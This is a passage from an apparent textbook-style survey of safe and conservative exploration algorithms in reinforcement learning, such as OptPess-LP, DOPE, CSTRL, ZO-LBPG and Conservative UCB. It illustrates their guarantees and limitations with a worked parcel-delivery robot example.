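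AlwaysSafe therefore calculates the highest cost the detailed policy could have under any transition probabilities consistent with the data. It plays the detailed policy only if this cost is within the budget, and otherwise plays the simple one. A policy whose cost is right at the budget may never pass this test, so one version of the algorithm plans with a tighter budget until the detailed policy passes. Simão and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, none of the policies played exceeds the budget.

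*Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) reports experiments, averaged over 100 runs, in which AlwaysSafe kept the expected cost within the budget throughout. OptCMDP exceeded the budget for hundreds of episodes in a task where the agent walked near a cliff. In the small test problem, only the version with the tighter budget reached the best safe reward without a violation. The experiments used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires, so they show that the method works on small problems but do not test the guarantee.

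The same deadlock occurred in a taxi task. The taxi was never allowed to run out of fuel, so the budget was zero. The learner could not plan with a tighter budget than that, so it kept to the simple policy, which was safe but not optimal.

The guarantee assumes that the expert's model is correct, and AlwaysSafe does not revise that model as data come in. If heavy parcels lengthen the robot's braking distance and the expert left weight out of the model, the calculated cost is wrong in every episode with a heavy load.

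### A belief about the environment and a way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return. Most exploration methods assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. This assumption fails for a helicopter that crashes or a rover that drives to the bottom of a steep crater. The paper's learner starts with a belief, a probability distribution over the ways the environment might work. It may follow only policies that would let it get home, if recalled at a random time, with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.98, called the safety level.

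The belief lets the learner judge whether a move is safe before trying it. In the simplest example, the learner moves on a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. It can go down any drop but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares. One move to the east is irreversible only if an unseen square on the way back has one particular height, so the learner knows before moving that the move is safe with probability 0.8.

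The learner needs its whole belief, meaning the probability it assigns to each possible environment, because averaging the environments into one model can be misleading. Suppose a door on the way home is either always open or permanently locked, each with probability one half. In the averaged model, each attempt to open the door succeeds with probability one half, so a learner that keeps trying always gets home eventually. In reality, there is a one-half probability that the door never opens and the learner is locked out permanently.

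Deciding whether any policy meets the safety level is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard). Moldovan and Abbeel instead use a stricter condition, which takes the averaged model and subtracts a penalty wherever the belief is uncertain. The stricter condition can make the learner too cautious, and in one of their grid examples it overestimated the risk of failure by a factor of two.

Tests of the method used real elevation data for a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars and a simulated rover that could go down slopes of 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees. The table gives the reduction in the rover's uncertainty about the terrain after 15,000 steps.

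| Safety level | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety condition | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety condition soon got stuck in a crater, and even the rover with the most cautious setting in the table learned more than twice as much. A rover that used only the averaged model, with a safety level of 0.98, did as badly as the one with no condition. At a safety level of 1, the rover could not explore. Even the safe settings therefore allow some risk of never returning, so they are less strict than a requirement of zero violations.

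The chosen probability of return is calculated from the belief about the terrain. If that belief treats loose sand as firm ground, a policy with a calculated return probability of 0.98 may strand the rover much more often than 2 times in 100.

### A fallback with room to spare

The most common assumption in constrained decision processes is that the learner knows a safe policy. This helps because the budget applies to average cost and the cost of an episode has an upper limit. For example, the back corridor might have an expected cost of 4, with no episode able to cost more than 20. If the parcel robot tries the unopened door with probability 0.375 and otherwise uses the corridor, its expected cost is at most 0.625 × 4 + 0.375 × 20 = 10, whatever is behind the door. Liu and colleagues (2021) build their zero-violation algorithm on such a policy.

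The permitted probability of trying the door depends on the slack. With a budget of 4, the robot could never try the door, and the deadlock would return. If the corridor's true cost is 6 instead of 4, the same mixture can cost 0.625 × 6 + 0.375 × 20 = 11.25, so the robot can exceed its budget even while following its rule exactly.

No such probability exists if a single mistake can do unlimited harm. For this case, Liaw and Plaut combine the option to abstain with smoothness. Their agent commits only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and only where the data do not show that committing is harmful. The region is larger for longer runs because the agent can tolerate larger losses over them. For situations drawn from one fixed distribution, regret grows more slowly than the run length T, but the bound worsens exponentially with the number of features that describe a situation.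 The method also assumes that abstaining is harmless, which is false for a car that stops in the middle of a motorway.

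## How can a learner with a known safe policy explore without any violation?

A learner that knows a safe policy with cost strictly below the budget can collect data with that policy, then move away from it only as far as the data allow. OptPess-LP (Liu et al., 2021) does this by choosing each policy with a linear program that is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. With high probability, every policy it plays stays within the budget.

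Suppose the building's manager gives the parcel robot a very cautious policy π0, under which it moves slowly along the back corridor. This policy has an expected cost of c0 = 2 and an expected reward of 6. The budget is still τ = 10, so the slack τ − c0 is 8.

### How OptPess-LP picks a policy

Before each episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. **Estimate from counts.** It averages past rewards and costs and estimates the transition probabilities from visit counts, as OptCMDP does.
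2. **Set a confidence width.** For each action in each state at each step, the width is β = √(Z/n), where n is the number of times the learner has tried it and Z = log(16S²AHK/δ).
3. **Estimate costs high.** It adds (1 + HS)β to each estimated cost.
4. **Estimate rewards high.** It adds an even larger multiple of β to each estimated reward.
5. **Test π0.** It computes the expected cost of π0 from the raised costs. If this pessimistic cost is at least (τ + c0)/2, it plays π0 in this episode.
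6. **Choose a policy.** Otherwise, it considers all policies whose pessimistic cost is at most τ and plays the one with the highest optimistic reward.

The factor 1 + HS in step 3 covers two kinds of error. The estimated cost of an action may be too low by β. Each of the S transition probabilities may also be off by β, which can change the expected cost of the remaining steps by up to Hβ, or HSβ in total. As long as the true values lie within the confidence widths, no policy's true cost exceeds its pessimistic cost. Every policy that passes step 6 is therefore safe, and π0 is safe by assumption.

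Unlike OptCMDP, which estimates costs low, OptPess-LP admits no unsafe policy, but it may leave out the best safe one.

### From one policy to many

For the robot, (τ + c0)/2 is 6, so it plays π0 until it can certify that the cost of π0 is below 6. Playing π0 provides the data for this, because the pessimistic cost of π0 depends only on the places where π0 takes the robot, so the robot needs no information about the lobby.

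Suppose the robot knows where each route leads and has to learn only the costs, so the factor 1 + HS becomes 1. In a run of a million episodes with δ = 0.01, Z is about 35. If the estimated cost is accurate, the pessimistic cost of π0 after n trips is 2 + 20√(35/n). This is 13.8 after 100 trips and 7.9 after 400, and falls to 6 after 875.

At that point the robot has 4 units of certified slack, half of the real slack. With no data, the lobby still has a pessimistic cost of about 118 per crossing, far above the true maximum of 20. But a policy that crosses the lobby with a small probability p and otherwise follows π0 has a pessimistic cost of about 6(1 − p) + 118p, which stays within 10 for p up to 3.6 per cent. If the robot had left the first phase as soon as π0 reached a pessimistic cost of 10, it would have had no slack for crossing the lobby.

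The few crossings then provide data about the lobby, which lowers its pessimistic cost and allows more crossings. If the slow corridor and the lobby are the only routes, training runs roughly like this:

| Corridor trips so far | Lobby crossings so far | Pessimistic cost of corridor | Pessimistic cost of lobby | Highest lobby probability allowed | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 875 | 0 | 6.0 | 118 | 3.6% | 2.5 |
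| 1,100 | 20 | 5.6 | 42.5 | 12% | 3.7 |
| 1,500 | 100 | 5.1 | 27.8 | 22% | 5.0 |
| 3,400 | 1,000 | 4.0 | 19.7 | 38% | 7.3 |
| 13,800 | 10,000 | 3.0 | 17.2 | 49% | 8.9 |
| 93,000 | 100,000 | 2.4 | 16.4 | 54% | 9.6 |

The best safe policy crosses the lobby with probability 57 per cent, which gives a cost of exactly 10 and a reward of 11.7. The robot's cost rises towards the budget from below, whereas OptCMDP's fell towards it from above. Each of the first 875 trips earns a reward of 6 instead of 11.7, which adds about 5,000 to the regret.

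### Why the reward bonus has to be larger

The usual argument for optimistic algorithms assumes that the best safe policy π★ is among the candidates, that its estimated reward is at least its true reward R(π★), and that the algorithm picks the candidate with the highest estimate. The chosen policy's estimate is then at least R(π★), so its true reward can be lower than R(π★) only if the estimate is too high, and data correct such overestimates.

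In OptPess-LP the argument fails, because π★ may be outside the certified set. An unfamiliar route also uses up a lot of the pessimistic budget, so the learner may prefer to fill that budget with a familiar, mediocre route and never collect the data it needs. Liu and colleagues solve this with a reward bonus large enough to make up for the missing policy. Its size follows from a short calculation:

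1. Let e be the amount by which the pessimistic cost of π★ exceeds the budget. Consider a mixture that follows π★ with probability g and π0 otherwise.
2. The pessimistic cost of π0 is at least (τ − c0)/2 below the budget. The mixture therefore fits the budget if g·e is at most (1 − g)(τ − c0)/2. The largest such g satisfies (1 − g)/g = 2e/(τ − c0).
3. The mixture can earn less than π★ by at most H(1 − g), because it gives up π★ in a share 1 − g of episodes.
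4. The bonus along the path of π★ counts only in the share g. To make up the loss, it must be at least H(1 − g)/g = 2He/(τ − c0).
5. The excess e is at most 2(1 + HS) times the sum of the widths along the path of π★. The extra bonus per unit of width is therefore 4H(1 + HS)/(τ − c0).

This is the extra term that Liu and colleagues add. In the simplified robot example it is 4 × 20/8 = 10 widths, on top of the ordinary bonus of 1 width. The mixture now has an estimated reward of at least R(π★), so the chosen policy does too. The drawback is that the learner overestimates rewards by more, in proportion to 1/(τ − c0), and the regret contains the same factor.

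### What the theorem promises

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that OptPess-LP plays is safe, and its regret is of order

H³√(S³AK) / (τ − c0)

ignoring logarithms, plus a term that hardly grows with K and covers the time spent on π0. Liu and colleagues show that the algorithm plays π0 for at most about H⁴S³A episodes, divided by τ − c0 or by its square, whichever is smaller.

These figures become very large when the robot must also learn the transition probabilities. With 100 states and 20 steps, the factor 1 + HS is 2,001, so the robot needs about 4 million times as many trips to reach the same pessimistic cost, or 3.5 billion instead of 875. The general bound gives 80 billion, before constants and logarithms. A robot that makes a hundred deliveries a day would stay on the safe policy π0 for its whole working life and learn nothing useful.

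### Leaving the safe policy sooner

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, implemented OptPess-LP and found that it behaves this way even on tiny problems, because its pessimism discourages exploration for too long. Their algorithm, DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration), keeps OptPess-LP's pessimistic costs and reward bonus but makes two changes.

The first is a smaller amount added to the costs. OptPess-LP allows for the same error, or width, in the probability of every possible next state, so with 100 states it adds up 100 equal widths. In DOPE, the width also depends on the estimated probability and is narrow for next states that rarely occur. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the main terms of the 100 widths add up to at most about 10 times the width of a single estimate.

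The second change adds further optimism by letting DOPE plan with the most favourable transition probabilities that the data still allow. This encourages exploration, but it could also make DOPE underestimate a policy's cost. Bura and colleagues prove that the amount added to the costs is large enough to offset this underestimate.

DOPE plays π0 for a fixed number of episodes and then switches to the planned policies. In the tests, it started from a cautious π0, the best policy for a budget one fifth of the real one. The two tasks were a circle of three states and a media stream that had to limit its use of a fast, expensive connection. Over 20 runs, DOPE and OptPess-LP never violated the constraint, while OptCMDP violated it heavily. DOPE's regret soon went from linear to square-root growth, but OptPess-LP's regret was still growing linearly when the media-streaming test ended. Starting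 DOPE from a less cautious π0 lowered its regret slightly.

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) identifies a small gap in DOPE's proof. The proof requires that the surcharge on each cost never rise as data come in, since otherwise π0 could leave the certified set after entering it. DOPE's surcharge can rise because it depends on estimated probabilities, which change. A slightly larger surcharge that depends only on the number of visits closes the gap.

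Yu and colleagues also tightened the analysis in an algorithm called DOPE+. An episode's total cost is at most H, so wrong transitions cannot cause large changes in the remaining cost independently at every step. Earlier proofs allowed a change of up to H at each step, which bounds the variances of the remaining cost, added up over the episode, by H³. Yu and colleagues show that this sum is at most 2H², which reduces the regret bound by a factor of √H. In a test of 200,000 episodes on the three-state task with H = 30, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE, and neither violated the constraint.

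| Algorithm | Regret, leading term | Episodes on π0, at most | For the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H³√(S³AK)/(τ − c0) | H⁴S³A/min{(τ − c0)², τ − c0} | 80 billion |
| DOPE | H³S√(AK)/(τ − c0) | H⁴S²A/(τ − c0)² | 100 million |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5·S√(AK)/(τ − c0) | H³S²A/(τ − c0)² | 5 million |

The table omits constants and logarithms. For problems with too many states to list, *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives an algorithm that keeps every episode safe with regret of order √K, if the problem is linear in known features. This algorithm also falls back on a known safe policy during training.

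### Mixing from the first episode

A learner can also start exploring at once if it tosses a coin between π0 and an exploratory policy, as in the example of the unopened door. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use this method for tasks with several rewards, such as speed and energy use, that the designer wants to balance. Their algorithm CSTRL first plans a candidate policy with costs estimated low, so that planning does not rule out the best safe policy. It then works out the candidate's highest possible cost U under the data, which is never more than H. If U is above the budget, the learner plays π0 for the whole episode with probability

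ψ = (U − τ) / (U − c0)

and the candidate otherwise. The expected cost is then at most (1 − ψ)U + ψc0, which is exactly τ.

In the first episode the robot has no data, so U is 20 and ψ is 10/18. The robot follows a completely random policy on about 44 per cent of its first deliveries, whereas OptPess-LP would follow π0 on all of them. As data come in, U falls and the robot needs π0 less often. Li and colleagues prove that every executed policy is safe with high probability, and that the returned policy's shortfall shrinks like 1/√T over T episodes. Their algorithm returns a single randomised policy, not a mixture of policies, and that policy is itself safe.

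"Safe" here describes the coin toss and the policy together. If the coin toss selects the candidate, the robot may run a whole episode at an expected cost of 20.

### When no safe policy is known at the start

Sometimes the designer knows that a safe policy exists but not which policy it is, so the learner cannot in general guarantee zero violation. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for the case where the designer knows only a cost level c0 that some safe policy achieves.

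The algorithm uses the multiplier method with a tightened budget. In episode k the budget is τ − εk, where the margin εk shrinks roughly like 1/√k. The algorithm uses low estimates of the costs, finds the best policy for the current multiplier by working backwards from the last step, and adjusts the multiplier by the estimated excess over the tightened budget. This avoids solving the linear program.

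The total excess over K episodes is at most the total estimation error, plus the final value of the dual variable, minus the sum of the margins. All three terms grow like √K, and Liu et al. choose margins large enough to cancel the other two. The remaining bound does not depend on K, but it applies only to the signed violation.

The fixed number is also large. The tightened problem is guaranteed to have a solution with room to spare only once εk is below half the slack, which for the robot is 4. With the paper's constants, this takes about 5 × 10¹³ episodes, and the bound allows violations throughout.

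Li and colleagues give a stronger guarantee for a learner that knows neither a safe policy nor its cost. Their method finds a safe policy first and explores afterwards. In the first phase, one learning algorithm ignores reward and looks for policies with low cost, while a second puts the most weight on the constraint with the least slack (the gap between the cost and its limit). The phase ends when the total slack observed under every constraint is too large to be explained by chance. The mixture of all policies played so far is then strictly safe. The learner uses this mixture as π0, with a cautious estimate of its cost, and switches to CSTRL.

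If the first phase lasts t episodes and the budget applies to the whole episode, the total violation is at most Ht, even when safe episodes are not allowed to offset unsafe ones. With high probability, every policy after that is safe. The phase takes at most about H⁴S²A/ζ² episodes, where ζ is the Slater constant. If π0 is the robot's lowest-cost policy, ζ is 8 and the formula gives 100 million episodes, before constants and logarithms. Because violations are unlikely after this phase, a designer could run it under supervision or in an empty building, provided that costs there are the same as in normal use.

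### Staying away from the boundary

The methods so far plan a whole new policy in each episode from tables of counts. When the policy is a large set of adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, training usually changes them in small steps. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, make such steps safe with a logarithmic barrier. In the notation of costs and budgets, the learner maximises

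R(π) + η log(τ − C(π))

where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without limit as the cost approaches the budget, so a policy close to the limit gains by moving back.

Suppose the robot starts from π0 and adjusts only p, the probability of crossing the lobby. Its reward is 6 + 10p, and its remaining room under the budget is 8 − 14p. The pull towards the lobby is a constant 10, and the push away from the limit is 14η divided by the remaining room, so the two balance when the room is 1.4η. With η = 1, the robot settles at a cost of 8.6 and earns 1 less reward than the best safe policy. With η = 0.1, it settles at a cost of 9.86 and earns 0.1 less.

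The barrier protects the learner only if no single step crosses it. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) limits each step so that no constraint loses more than half of its remaining room. If the robot starts with 8 units of room, the next policy has at least 4 and the one after that at least 2, so the room can shrink but never reaches zero.

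ZO-LBPG trains language models from human judgments, aiming to make answers more helpful while keeping the average harmlessness score above a threshold. The learner sees only people's yes-or-no answers about whether one response is better than another and whether a response is acceptable, not numerical scores. To decide how to update the model, it changes the parameters slightly in many random directions and asks people to compare the answers before and after. People are therefore exposed to the slightly changed models too, and an earlier guarantee for log-barrier methods did not cover those models.

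ZO-LBPG handles the uncertainty in three ways:

- It estimates the room under each constraint low, which strengthens the push away from the limit.
- It estimates high how fast the room changes along a step, which shortens the step.
- It keeps the random changes so small that they use up at most half of the room that every main policy is sure to have.

With high probability, every policy is then strictly safe, including those used only to collect comparisons. The proof requires a starting policy with a known amount of room under every constraint and, near any limit, a direction that increases the room under all constraints that are close to being violated. The guaranteed room shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints.

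High accuracy takes a lot of data because the estimate of the remaining room appears in a denominator. A small error in that estimate matters more as the policy approaches the limit. For an error of ε in the final reward, the number of responses grows as 1/ε⁶ and the number of human judgments as 1/ε⁸. Halving the error therefore takes 64 times as many responses and 256 times as many judgments.

Chen and colleagues compared ZO-LBPG with a primal-dual method on a random problem with six states, three actions and three constraints. Of the primal-dual policies, 67 or 69 per cent broke a constraint, depending on how noisy the judgments were. None of the ZO-LBPG policies broke a constraint, but the method's final reward was lower.

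The next experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, with simulated judges and only eight adjustable parameters. The primal-dual method broke the constraint in 43.5 per cent of its updates and raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.94. ZO-LBPG stayed within the constraint by some margin throughout and reached 2.74. Part of the primal-dual method's advantage came from unsafe policies, but its safe ones still averaged 2.86.

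### What the assumption demands

All the methods with zero violation must be given a policy that is safe in the real environment. For a self-driving car, Li and colleagues suggest a rule-based controller that puts avoiding collisions first and obeys strict speed limits. For language models, Chen and colleagues suggest a model already fine-tuned on examples. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) obtains the starting policy by training in a simulator or on recorded data. In tests on real hardware, its method, SOOPER, improved on such a policy while satisfying the constraint throughout learning. But a policy trained in a simulator is a safe start only if the simulator does not underestimate the costs.

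The safe policy π0 also needs slack between its cost c0 and the limit τ. For DOPE and DOPE+, the time spent following π0 grows with the inverse square of τ − c0, so the robot would have to follow a π0 with a cost of 9.5 for 256 times as long as one with a cost of 2.

Algorithms depend on c0 in different ways. The table shows what happens when the designer believes that π0 has a cost of 2 but its true cost is different. The last column gives the expected cost of CSTRL's first episode if the random policy has a cost of 20.

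| True cost of π0 | OptPess-LP | CSTRL, first episode |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | safe, and learns | 10.0 |
| 4 | safe, and leaves π0 later | 11.1 |
| 8 | safe, but plays π0 forever | 13.3 |
| 12 | over budget by 2 in every episode | 15.6 |

OptPess-LP calculates the costs of other policies from data, so it does not use c0 to certify them. If c0 is too low, the test in step 5 becomes harder to pass. With a true cost of 8, the pessimistic cost never falls below 6, so the robot keeps running the policy it started with and stays safe by accident. With a true cost of 12, it is stuck on a policy that violates the budget every time, and it has no rule for stopping. CSTRL uses c0 to set the odds of its coin toss, so any underestimate can lead directly to a violation.

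Overestimating c0 does not compromise safety as long as the estimate stays below τ, but it slows exploration and worsens the regret bound. If the designer estimates c0 at 6 and its true value is 2, CSTRL's first episode has a cost of at most 7.1.

A learner can therefore measure c0 first and deliberately overestimate it. Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both describe a phase in which the learner plays π0 until its average observed cost is clearly below the budget, then adds a safety margin to that average. The resulting estimate exceeds c0 by at most half of the true slack. By the formula of Li and colleagues, in a run of a million episodes, a robot with a slack of 8 needs at most about 1,000 trips for this phase, while one with a slack of 0.5 needs up to about 250,000.

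This removes the need to know c0, but π0 must still be safe. If π0 costs 12, the measuring phase never ends, and the learner exceeds the budget throughout the run. The proofs also assume that transitions and costs stay the same from episode to episode. If the company moves a busy department next to the back corridor after the robot has measured it, π0 may no longer be safe, and the old data will keep its estimated cost too low for some time.

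## Is it enough never to do much worse than the current policy?

The zero-violation methods so far need someone to define a cost signal and a budget. Conservative exploration needs neither. It requires the learner to earn at least nearly as much reward as a baseline policy, usually the one already in use, would have earned, so harm counts only if it lowers the reward.

Suppose the company already runs the parcel robot on a fixed plan, which crosses the lobby on a quarter of deliveries and takes the back corridor on the rest. The plan earns 0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 8 = 10 per episode. The manager would like a better plan but accepts a loss of at most 10 per cent while the robot looks for one. Write r0 for the baseline's expected reward, here 10, and α for the tolerance, here 0.1. After every episode k, the policies played so far must satisfy

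R(π1) + R(π2) + … + R(πk) ≥ (1 − α) · k · r0

### Saving up for exploration

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies this rule for multi-armed bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options. It gives the example of a company whose website earns a little from every click. The manager suspects that a different page would earn more, but the company needs the cash and cannot afford to fall more than 10 per cent below what the current page would have earned at any point. Standard bandit algorithms could break this limit because they experiment so much at the start.

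The solution is to save first. Each baseline episode earns the robot 10 where the rule asks for 9, so it puts 1 in the bank. An untested policy might earn nothing, which would take 9 out again. Nine baseline episodes therefore pay for one exploratory episode:

| Episode | Policy | Reward, at worst | Total so far | Total required | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | baseline | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
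| 5 | baseline | 10 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 9 | baseline | 10 | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 10 | untested | 0 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 11 | baseline | 10 | 100 | 99 | 1 |

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, keeps such an account from estimates. In each round it does the following:

1. It computes a high and a low estimate of each option's average reward from the data so far. The low estimate is never below zero.
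2. It proposes the option with the highest high estimate, as ordinary optimistic algorithms do.
3. It adds up the low estimates of all past choices and of the proposed one, counting baseline rounds at r0, and subtracts 90 per cent of what the baseline would have earned.
4. If the result is at least zero, it plays the proposed option. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

The algorithm repeats step 3 with its latest estimates, so it deducts less for early trials if their low estimates rise. Suppose the robot has tried a new route 20 times and its low estimate for that route is still 0. The trials have taken 20 × 9 = 180 from the bank. If more data raise the low estimate to 8, the same trials take only 20 × 1 = 20, and the robot can use the other 160 for further exploration. Once the robot finds a route that is certain to earn 12, every trip on it adds 3 to the bank, and the robot has little further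 need for the baseline.

A simpler method would play the baseline until the bank could cover any loss an ordinary algorithm might make, and then run that algorithm. Wu and colleagues show that this builds a far larger bank than necessary. The simple method's regret over K rounds with A alternatives is of order √(AK)/(αr0), while that of Conservative UCB is of order √(AK) + A/(αr0). For example, with rewards between 0 and 1, a baseline that earns r0 = 0.5, a tolerance of α = 10 per cent and four alternatives, the simple method has a regret of 40,000 after a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Conservative UCB has 2,080, and an algorithm with no constraint has 2,000. Wu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm that satisfies the constraint can do much better than Conservative UCB in the worst case.

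The test problem had a baseline with an average reward of 0.5, one better option at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, the constrained algorithm's average regret approached that of the unconstrained one as the runs grew longer. The constrained algorithm did only slightly worse when it also had to learn the baseline's reward.

### When actions change the state

The page shown to one website visitor doesn't affect the next visitor, but a robot that has driven to the far end of a building has to start its next action from there. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) asked what it should mean never to do much worse than the current policy in a Markov decision process without episodes.

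Returning to the baseline no longer refills the bank immediately. If an experiment has left the robot far from the depot, the baseline first has to bring it back, and meanwhile the robot earns less than if it had followed the baseline from the start. An exploratory policy can look acceptable for one step but lead to places where no policy earns much for a while.

No algorithm can guarantee the most natural requirement, that the rewards the learner has received never fall below 90 per cent of those the baseline would have received. If every delivery earns 20 or 0 with equal probability, even a learner that copies the baseline exactly has a one-in-four chance of earning 0 on its first delivery when the baseline's own run would have earned 20. An allowance for bad luck would have to grow like √t over t steps, so the rule would become looser over time.

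Garcelon and colleagues considered two other versions and rejected them:

| Quantity to compare with the baseline | Problem |
|---|---|
| Long-run average reward of each policy played | A policy may earn far less than its long-run average before it settles |
| Expected reward of the whole learning process, averaged over every way training could have gone | The learner sees only one run, so it cannot estimate this average well |

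Their own version treats the policies played so far as a fixed sequence and compares its expected reward with the baseline's, both from the original starting state. Using expected rewards removes the luck in individual rewards, and the learner can check the comparison with its own data.

The algorithm, CUCRL2, works in phases. At the start of each phase it finds the policy with the highest average reward under the most favourable model that the data allow. It then recalculates that policy's average under the least favourable model, and plays the policy only if the following total is not negative:

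- the lowest reward that all past policies and the proposed one could have earned,
- minus an allowance for the starting state in each phase,
- minus 90 per cent of what the baseline would have earned from the beginning.

Otherwise the algorithm plays the baseline for the phase. It must run this test before it knows how long the phase will last, so it lets each phase last at most one step longer than the previous one.

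The allowance for the starting state makes saving slower. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per step, and its total reward can vary by up to 3 depending on the starting state. A baseline phase adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 per step to the bank but loses 3 for the allowance, so it must last more than 60 steps to add anything.

Total regret over T steps is still of order √T, as it is without the constraint. The number of steps spent on the baseline can also grow like √T, whereas in bandits it hardly grows. The proof assumes every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, so the guarantee does not cover permanent damage.

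Garcelon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated shop that can hold six items and must decide each month how many to order. The baseline earned 0.565 per month on average and the best policy 0.603. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 always met the constraint. The unconstrained algorithm violated it for a considerable share of the first 15,000 steps, especially when the tolerance was small. CUCRL2 also followed the baseline for longer when the tolerance was smaller.

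Tasks with episodes are much easier, because the robot starts each delivery from the same place and the baseline earns r0 whenever the robot plays it. The rule is the same as for bandits, with a policy in place of an option. The number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

### A floor under every episode

Saved reward also permits a long run of bad episodes. After 900 baseline episodes, the robot has saved 900 units of reward, enough to allow 100 episodes in a row with no reward. It could deliver no parcels in all 100 without ever breaking the rule.

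Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, forbid this. With high probability, every policy must have an expected reward of at least γ. For the robot, γ is 9, which leaves a tolerated loss of κ = r0 − γ = 1 in each episode. Unused tolerance does not carry over to later episodes. They give the example of a robot learning to walk, where each episode is a complete walk and good earlier episodes do not undo damage in a later one.

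The robot can still explore by mixing policies, playing an untested one with probability 0.1 and the baseline otherwise. Its expected reward is then at least 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, whatever the untested policy earns. Zero-violation methods for cost budgets, such as the one in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, also rely on mixtures with a safe policy. Internet companies do something similar when they show a new page to 10 per cent of their visitors.

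Li, Huang and colleagues developed two algorithms. EpsMix, like CSTRL, tosses a coin at the start of each episode, with the odds set so that the low estimates for the baseline and an optimistic policy average exactly γ. StepMix instead switches from one policy to the other within the episode:

1. It computes an optimistic policy from the data so far.
2. It builds 21 candidates for an episode of 20 steps. Each follows the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy for the rest, with h from 0 to 20.
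3. It computes a low estimate of each candidate's reward and finds the smallest h for which this estimate is at least γ.
4. It mixes that candidate with the next bolder one, which switches one step earlier, so that the low estimate of the mixture is exactly γ.

Suppose the candidate with 15 baseline steps has a low estimate of 9.2 and the one with 14 has 8.7. The two differ only at step 15. StepMix follows the optimistic policy at that step with probability (9.2 − 9) / (9.2 − 8.7) = 0.4, which gives a low estimate of 0.6 × 9.2 + 0.4 × 8.7 = 9. If h is 0, the robot plays the optimistic policy throughout. If even the baseline's low estimate is below 9, it plays the baseline to collect more data.

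As K grows, the regret of both algorithms is of order √(H³SAK), which is the best possible rate even without a constraint. The constraint only adds a term that does not grow with K, apart from logarithmic factors. In DOPE and OptPess-LP, a small slack multiplies the whole regret by a large factor.

The difference comes from how far the best policy is from the limit. With a cost budget, the best safe policy often sits exactly on the limit, so a cautious estimate excludes it however much data the learner has. With a floor of 9, a policy that earns 16 has 7 units to spare. The learner can certify that policy once its estimates are accurate to within 7, and after that the constraint no longer restricts the learner. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes conservative exploration, which restricts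 the learner on its way to the best policy, from a cost budget, which can change which policy is best.

The added term can still be very large. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and κ = 1, the formula allows about 320 million episodes at the baseline's level, before constants and logarithms. In experiments with five states, five actions and three steps, both algorithms reached the best policy without falling below the floor, while an unconstrained algorithm fell below it early on.

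Li, Huang and colleagues also compared their algorithms with DOPE and OptPess-LP on a problem with four states. For this they turned the floor into a cost budget, setting the cost of each step to 1 minus its reward and the budget to H − γ, which would be 20 − 9 = 11 for the parcel robot. DOPE was the first to leave the baseline but had much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix, while OptPess-LP never left the baseline.

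Like CSTRL's guarantee, the EpsMix guarantee covers the coin toss and the policy together. Over ten deliveries, an EpsMix robot that knows nothing about a new policy tries it once on average, as often as a robot that builds up an allowance for nine episodes and uses it on the tenth. The person waiting for the delivery on which the robot tries the new policy is no better off. The floor does prevent the run of 100 bad episodes, because the robot can't use past good episodes to raise the odds of trying the new policy above 1 in 10.

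### Testing a policy on data from other policies

These algorithms depend on a table of visit counts for every state and action, and no such table can be kept when positions and speeds vary continuously. Daoudi and colleagues replaced the table with importance sampling, which estimates a policy's reward from episodes played under other policies.

Suppose the robot has eight recorded deliveries under the baseline, two through the lobby (16 each) and six through the corridor (8 each). It wants to know what a policy that crosses the lobby half of the time would earn. The new policy takes the lobby twice as often as the baseline, so each lobby delivery counts double, and each corridor delivery counts 0.5/0.75 = 2/3. The estimate is

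(2 × 2 × 16 + 6 × 2/3 × 8) / 8 = 12

which is correct. The robot never had to estimate where its actions lead, because both policies face the same transition probabilities and these cancel out.

In each episode the algorithm, COPTIMIST, picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate. It plays this policy only if the pessimistic estimates for the policies played so far and the new one add up to at least 90 per cent of the baseline's total. With high probability the constraint holds throughout, and the regret is of the same order as without the constraint.

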